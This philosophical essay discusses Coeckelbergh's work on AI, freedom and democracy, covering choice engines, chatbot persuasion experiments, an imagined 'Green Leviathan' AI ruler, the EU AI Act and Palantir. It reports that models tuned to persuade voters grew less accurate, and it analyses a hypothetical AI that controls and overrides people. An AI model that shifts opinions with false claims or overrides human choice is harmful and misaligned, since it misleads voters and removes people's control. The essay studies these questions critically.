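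Cass Sunstein, who co-wrote *Nudge*, proposes AI "choice engines" that would help people choose cars, insurance or medical treatment, according to Cosmos Institute's *Brave New Nudge*, an essay critical of his paper "Liberal AI". Sunstein reads Mill as defending freedom of choice because individuals know their own circumstances best. AI may be better than they are at identifying the facts they lack and the biases they have. A choice engine could therefore supply the facts and correct for the biases while leaving every option open. Sunstein accepts that this is paternalism, and wants regulation to stop designers from using such engines for their own ends.

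Coeckelbergh already grants that people can opt out of nudges, so pointing to the opt-out doesn't answer him. A much better answer is that a nudge can give people useful information. If an AI system shows a buyer that the cheaper car will cost her more in fuel over five years, she gains a reason she didn't have, so she governs her choice better.

Cosmos Institute's essay gives two replies in defence of autonomy. The first is that people develop judgement by using it, as Mill also thought, so someone who accepts an engine's advice for ten years may lose the ability to question it. The essay cites a study in which high-school students using ChatGPT scored 48% higher on practice work but 17% lower on exams taken without it. But those students were supposed to be learning, whereas few people want to become good at choosing car insurance. A person who knowingly leaves that choice to software has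 still made her own decision.

The other reply is more worrying for Sunstein. To correct someone's biases, an engine has to classify some of her wishes as biases. Cake at ten in the evening might be a failure of self-control or a pleasure she values. If the engine settles the question, it also sets the standard for what counts as helping her. Coeckelbergh's complaint that somebody else decides what is good for her applies here, though it did not in the canteen. Sunstein could answer it by letting her see and change the standard, but the engine would then sometimes have to allow choices that it calculates to be mistakes.

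### What the persuasion experiments measure

Two groups of researchers published large experiments on political persuasion by chatbots in December 2025. Hackenburg and colleagues, in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence*, tested 19 language models on 707 political issues with 76,977 participants in Britain. They compared people whose opinions the models tried to change in conversation with a control group. Training a model to persuade made it up to 51% more persuasive, and better instructions made it up to 27% more persuasive. The most persuasive set-up moved opinions by about 16 points on a 100-point scale. The models persuaded mainly by supplying a lot of information, but the methods that made them more persuasive also made their claims less accurate.

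In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin and colleagues randomly assigned 2,306 Americans before the 2024 presidential election to talk with a model that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. The pro-Harris model moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris on a 100-point scale, and the pro-Trump model moved likely Harris voters about 1.5 points towards Trump. Similar experiments in Canada and Poland in 2025 moved opposition voters by around 10 points. These models also relied mostly on factual claims and evidence, some of which were wrong.

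These effects are substantial, and today's models are more capable. But the experiments measured how far people changed their minds, and a good teacher also changes people's minds. Voters who learn about a candidate's tax policy and like her better for it have exercised their epistemic agency. Under Sætra and Mills's classification, this is rational persuasion. It would be different if the voters changed their minds because of a statistic the chatbot had made up. Researchers could find out how often that happens by correcting the false claims afterwards and measuring how much of the shift remains.

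The loss of accuracy gives Coeckelbergh some support. In *LLMs, Truth, and Democracy*, he warns that indifference to truth makes it easy for politicians to manipulate people, with the help of AI if they need it. The British results offer less support for his Cambridge Analytica example, because tailoring the arguments to the individual made little difference. They do not settle the question for feeds and online shops, which can time their influence and don't need to make arguments.

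## How does AI threaten republican freedom, and what would protect it?

In *Green Leviathan*, Coeckelbergh considers controlling people in order to save them, which is harder to object to than manipulating them for profit.

### The Green Leviathan

*Freedom in the Age of Climate Change* (Ritter, 2022) retells the story that opens Coeckelbergh's book. An eco-terrorist leaves prison after twenty years and is delighted to find that his side has won and that humanity and nature have both survived. But their survival depended on smart technology that controls and manipulates everyone's behaviour, so the green world is now a prison too. The book's title refers to Thomas Hobbes's Leviathan, the absolute ruler he thought people needed to keep them from a brutal and miserable life.

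In his 2023 essay, Coeckelbergh imagines an AI that rules people because they would otherwise destroy their planet. He compares it to the Grand Inquisitor in Dostoevsky's *The Brothers Karamazov*, who believes the Church should relieve people of the burden of free will. Coeckelbergh calls the scenario science fiction, but he thinks it illustrates a real dilemma. If governments leave people alone, people keep their negative freedom but the climate gets worse. To prevent that, governments would have to either coerce people, which destroys negative freedom, or nudge them, which he thinks violates their autonomy.

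Coeckelbergh then concedes that "a combination of coercion and nudging seems needed," even though he says in the same paragraph that covert manipulation destroys positive freedom. He also thinks climate change calls for global governance, which would use both methods and could use AI to help.

The dilemma is weaker than it looks. Coeckelbergh himself says there is a middle way, which many European countries attempt. He also uses "authoritarianism" to mean two things, restricting people a lot and ruling them without giving them a say. An elected parliament that bans petrol cars restricts its citizens more than a dictator who lets everyone drive, but only the dictator is authoritarian.

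### Freedom as capability

Coeckelbergh's own solution is to rethink what freedom is. He follows Martha Nussbaum and the economist Amartya Sen, who understand freedom as capabilities, or what people are actually able to do with their lives. His examples include living a long life, living with others and taking part in politics.

Suppose a government bans petrol cars. If freedom is only the absence of interference, a woman in central Vienna and a woman in a mountain village lose the same option. In terms of capabilities, the woman in Vienna loses very little because she can take the tram, while the villager may lose her job. The government could run a bus to restore most of what the villager lost. Climate change also takes away capabilities, for example when drought ruins a farmer or the sea floods a Pacific island. So a government that does nothing isn't protecting freedom, which makes the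 laissez-faire side of the dilemma much less appealing.

The authoritarian side is more of a problem. If freedom means flourishing, the Green Leviathan can claim to make people free by keeping them healthy, safe and well fed, even against their will. Berlin feared that positive freedom would be abused in this way.

Coeckelbergh replies that political participation is one of the capabilities, so an AI that excludes people from politics makes them less free even if it feeds them well. According to Ritter, he also denies that anyone can derive the good life from nature or tradition. Like the philosopher John Dewey, he thinks citizens have to work it out together, by experiment. These replies deal with the AI dictator, but they work less well against a majority. If 60% of voters decide that nobody can flourish while eating meat, the other 40% have taken part in politics and can still be forced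 to give up meat in the name of their own freedom.

Most climate policy doesn't need this argument. Mill's harm principle, which Coeckelbergh accepts, already lets a government restrict emissions because they harm other people. The government can then admit that it is restricting the meat-eater's freedom, without having to claim that it is making him freer.

### What is wrong with a benevolent ruler?

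Suppose the Green Leviathan rules well. It gives everyone a generous travel allowance and has never refused a request from a woman who flies to see her sister every spring. A republican would still call her unfree, because the AI could refuse her next request without giving a reason, and she could neither appeal nor vote it out. She may also start avoiding anything she thinks the AI might hold against her. Hamilton (2025), in *Digital Domination*, quotes Pettit's image of freedom, which requires both that the doors are open and that there is "no doorkeeper who can close a door" more or less without penalty.

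An AI ruler is a harder case for republicans if people know that it will never treat them badly, because then they face neither interference nor the risk of it. In practice, nobody could know this about a ruler with so much power.

Hamilton discusses a paper by Jacob Sparks and Athmeya Jayaram, who argue that automated government might reduce domination because algorithms have no will of their own, leave officials less discretion, and aren't swayed by hunger or bad moods. But Sparks and Jayaram add that if a bank uses an algorithm to decide who gets a loan, customers must be able to challenge its decisions, or the algorithm may simply carry out its creators' will. The claim that algorithms have no will is least convincing for the Green Leviathan, an imagined system that pursues a goal and overrides people who get in the way.

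Companies can be benevolent masters too. In his April 2026 interview with Hulstaert, Coeckelbergh discussed Anthropic, an AI company that had reportedly refused on ethical grounds to give the Pentagon full access to its technology. When Hulstaert asked whether this made Anthropic the more ethical company, Coeckelbergh replied that sorting companies into good and bad was too simple. He said that armed forces had used Anthropic's technology to select targets, and that the company had trained its model on his books without his permission. A republican would not need to settle whether Anthropic is good, because even if its motives were excellent, the public would be relying on them, and a new chief executive could have different ones.

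### Contestation and the common good

In *Green Leviathan*, as Hamilton observes, the word "republican" refers to Plato's *Republic*, not to Pettit. In the 2024 book, by contrast, unaccountable power is a central complaint. Ahn quotes Coeckelbergh's metaphor of a ship: "We do not steer but we are steered." In this metaphor, people are at worst the rowers, who supply the data that makes others rich. When a company or government uses an algorithm to make a decision about someone, that person may be unable to find out why or get the decision changed.

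Coeckelbergh gives the theory behind this in *Artificial intelligence, the common good, and the democratic deficit in AI governance* (2025, published online in 2024). He starts by noting that almost everyone, including the large AI companies, says AI should serve the common good. The *common good* is what benefits the members of a political community together. Aristotle thought that a ruler who used the city for private benefit corrupted it, and that citizens should govern themselves.

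Philosophers disagree about how to determine the common good. Some derive it from human nature or human needs. Others think this lets the powerful impose their own view, so they would leave the answer to a fair democratic procedure. Coeckelbergh takes a position in between and thinks people can agree in advance on general goods such as security, a clean environment and a fair society, but should keep arguing about what these mean in practice. For example, nearly everyone wants security, but people disagree about whether it justifies face recognition at a railway station.

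Coeckelbergh takes the idea of contestation from Pettit, who holds that a law can restrict people without violating their freedom if they can challenge it and, in effect, edit it. Coeckelbergh asks more of citizens than Pettit does. He argues that they have a civic duty to help produce the common good as well as vote on it. His example is hacker communities, which could show others how to use AI differently on social media. He also wants the community to include migrants and asylum seekers who are not yet citizens, and leaves open how far it should extend to future generations.

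A person who neglects this duty doesn't obviously become less free. Someone who works two jobs and has no time for public meetings still has republican freedom if she can appeal against a decision about her benefits and win. Coeckelbergh would say that taking part is valuable in itself. That may be true, but it is a claim about a good life or a good society, not only about freedom from unaccountable power.

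### The AI Act and the democratic deficit

Coeckelbergh calls the gap between principles and rules a democratic deficit. Officials and companies agree that AI should be fair, safe and transparent, then go straight to legal clauses and technical settings without giving citizens a part in deciding what those words mean. With ChatGPT, he says, chief executives and their boards decide what the common good is.

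His main example is the European Union's AI Act. In December 2023 a small group of negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states' governments settled crucial parts of the law in "trilogue" talks. Coeckelbergh objects that citizens could neither take part nor contest the result. He adds that there had been no broad public discussion of how to balance security against freedom, or of how far states should regulate AI. That balance was at issue in one of the hardest disputes in the talks, over when police may use live face recognition in public places.

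He is right that the talks were closed, but "no possibility" of contesting the result is too strong. The Parliament and the governments both had to vote on the text in 2024 before it became law, voters can remove the politicians who backed it, and courts can review it. These later checks count by Pettit's standard, which doesn't require a citizen to take part in the talks if she has an effective way to object afterwards.

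A traveller whom a camera has wrongly flagged may have a way to object, but it may not be effective. Contestation protects people equally only if they have roughly equal means to use it, and what has happened since the talks gives Coeckelbergh a better argument than the talks themselves. He told Hulstaert that under the current European Commission the rules are already getting weaker while the power of big technology companies grows. The law was therefore open to change, but people with lawyers, lobbyists and time are much better placed to change it than the traveller is.

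### Assemblies, schools and regulation

Coeckelbergh thinks elections and parliaments are not enough, so he suggests citizens' assemblies, in which ordinary people study a question together and make recommendations. He also suggests deliberative polling, which combines an opinion poll with discussions between the participants, experts and politicians. Experts would still decide how to read a CT scan, for example, but citizens could discuss whether hospitals should use AI to read scans and who should benefit from the savings.

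He also wants schools to teach pupils how AI works, how to use it and how to argue with people they disagree with. He rejects the liberal idea that the state and its teachers can be entirely neutral about the common good, although he says they must not define it in an authoritarian way. Berlin's worry applies here too. A teacher who leads a discussion about whether the police should have face recognition is doing what Coeckelbergh asks, but he doesn't say how a school would stop a ministry from telling the teacher which conclusion civic virtue requires.

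Regulation is part of Coeckelbergh's answer, but he told Hulstaert that it is not enough and that Europe must also build technology good enough to compete. His reaction to Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, helps to explain why. Altman had described a future in which private companies sell metered AI, like water or electricity. Coeckelbergh replied that he wants a future in which people like Altman may not make money from "our collective knowledge, intelligence and communication". For a republican, the main problem with this arrangement would be that the supplier could raise the price or cut people off at will. That is why water companies usually have regulators, and AI companies could have them too. According to Ahn, Coeckelbergh also raises public ownership and cooperatives in the 2024 book, but endorses neither.

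The assemblies would do less for republican freedom than he suggests. An assembly might have about a hundred members, and if the government is free to ignore its report, everyone else is in the same position as before. If an algorithm refuses someone a loan, they gain more from a right to an explanation and an appeal to a human who can overrule it. Assemblies are better suited to deciding on rules, such as whether banks may use that kind of algorithm at all, but they would still need a government that is obliged to answer them.

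### "Technofascism"

By 2026 Coeckelbergh had moved from an imaginary AI ruler to actual companies and governments. Coeckelbergh (2026), in *Technofascism*, argues that digital technologies, the way companies and states govern them, and the politics around them mirror features of historical fascism. He draws on the classic literature on fascism and totalitarianism, and ends by calling for resistance and for systemic changes to technology and society. In the interview with Hulstaert he listed some of the features:

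- Private companies as well as states watch people and steer their behaviour.
- Social media stir up hostility between "us" and "them".
- Propaganda has become more targeted and harder to see.
- People hand decisions to technical systems, which acquire the authority that bureaucracies used to have.
- Political power and big technology companies are growing together, and companies such as Palantir add a new militarism.

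Palantir sells data and surveillance software to armies, intelligence agencies and police forces. DW's *Palantir* (2026) reports that in April 2026 the company posted a 22-point political manifesto on X that went well beyond normal corporate communications. In *Palantir's social media manifesto is a blueprint for technofascism*, Coeckelbergh (2026) describes the company as trying to build "the new Leviathan", which offers security in exchange for freedom and democracy. He grants that companies may take part in political debate, but objects on largely republican grounds that Palantir is unelected and not accountable to the public, and that it promotes a model that concentrates power in systems it controls.

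The comparison with fascism is less useful than this objection. Communist East Germany also watched its citizens closely, and democratic parties also target their advertising, so a list of resemblances does not show that a system is fascist or which of its features is most dangerous. *Digital Fascism and Digital Capitalism* is more cautious. It argues that digital, financial and fossil-fuel companies fund and legitimise authoritarian politics, and that the resulting "authoritarian digital capitalism" *can* turn into fascism. Coeckelbergh was also cautious when Hulstaert pressed him, saying that we are not yet living in a complete nightmare and that technology does not automatically lead to any one outcome.

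It also matters who has the power. If police misuse Palantir's software, the police are the ones who dominate the people they stop, and they might do the same with a competitor's product. The company gains power of its own when its customers can no longer see what the software does or manage without it. Coeckelbergh comes close to saying this when he warns that it gets harder to reverse course as the systems become embedded. Whether or not it accepts the term "technofascism", a government could reduce that danger by insisting on contracts it can end and software that outsiders can inspect.

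### Non-domination as the only test

Hamilton wants to treat republican freedom separately from other kinds of freedom, and complains that Coeckelbergh's 2024 book includes it in a broader analysis of democratic values. Maas, in *Freedom in the Digital Age*, also makes non-domination the standard for digital technology.

In one of Hamilton's examples, a man shopping online for an engagement ring uses a private browser window because targeted advertisements might otherwise give away the surprise. Nobody has interfered with him, but he has changed his behaviour because of what an algorithm he has no control over might do. In one of Hamilton's more serious, political examples, Elon Musk complied with the Turkish leadership's demands to censor some content on X before an election, and Turkish citizens had no way to hold him to account.

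This approach has a big advantage over the argument about autonomy. Hamilton accepts that recent research has eased some fears about social media algorithms radicalising people, but he can still say that a company's *power* to shape what millions of people see is a problem, even if the company has hardly used it. For the autonomy argument, Coeckelbergh needs evidence about how much feeds change people's beliefs, and that evidence is mixed.

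The philosophers Claire Benn and Seth Lazar give another reason to prefer an argument about power. In *What's Wrong with Automated Influence* (2022), they consider the complaints that targeted influence invades privacy, exploits people and manipulates them. They think each complaint is stronger as a claim about the structure of society than as a claim about what a company does to one individual. One advertisement for running shoes may do a person no serious wrong, but a system in which a few companies can influence whole populations raises the question of what entitles them to that power. This weakens Coeckelbergh's claim that nudging destroys the autonomy of the person nudged, but it supports his political argument. It also suggests that the ring shopper is a poor example for Hamilton to start with.

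Under Hamilton's test, domination exists almost everywhere. He agrees that television and newspapers have similar power, so a government cannot use the test alone to decide where to act first. He also overrates some remedies. He counts the "Not Interested" button on social media as a form of counter-power for users, but a company that can remove the button whenever it likes still has the power of the kind master.

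Coeckelbergh's broader view is more helpful for deciding what purposes AI should serve. A platform could satisfy Hamilton by explaining its recommendations and letting users change them, even if each user were still alone with a separate feed. Coeckelbergh would object that such a platform does nothing to help people build a common world. He also explains why citizens would bother to use their rights, which matters because an appeal procedure protects few people if hardly anyone has the knowledge or the will to appeal.

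Coeckelbergh's approach leaves him without a clear answer when democracy and freedom conflict. Hamilton points out that a democratic community's moral standards may themselves violate some members' republican freedom. If a citizens' assembly, after careful discussion, approved face recognition that often misidentifies a small minority, Hamilton could immediately say that the minority needs a way to block or challenge the decision. Coeckelbergh would probably agree, since he wants contestation to be open to everyone and says that constitutional rights should support democratic institutions. But his common-good paper explicitly sets aside the relation between rights and the common good, on which this case depends.

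### Can global institutions do the job?

Both philosophers want institutions above the nation state, because the companies operate across borders. Ritter, who admires *Green Leviathan*, doubts whether strong, democratic global institutions are politically possible. He makes the same point about education, and concedes that Coeckelbergh's ideas may seem unrealistic.

Coeckelbergh's own experience gives some support to the doubt. He told Hulstaert that the UN panel on AI, which he joined in 2026, is meant to give governments knowledge on which to base global policy, much as the climate panel does. It writes no laws, and he said its mandate leaves out military uses, which he has criticised internally. The climate panel has advised governments since 1988, and global emissions are far higher now than then.

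A stronger body would raise the problem of the Green Leviathan again, since an institution able to discipline the largest AI companies could also dominate citizens. Hamilton's model for such an institution is the European Union, which is also Coeckelbergh's main example of the democratic deficit. They may both be right, because the EU can impose rules on companies that might ignore a small member state, but an individual citizen has very little say in those rules and would have even less in a world body.
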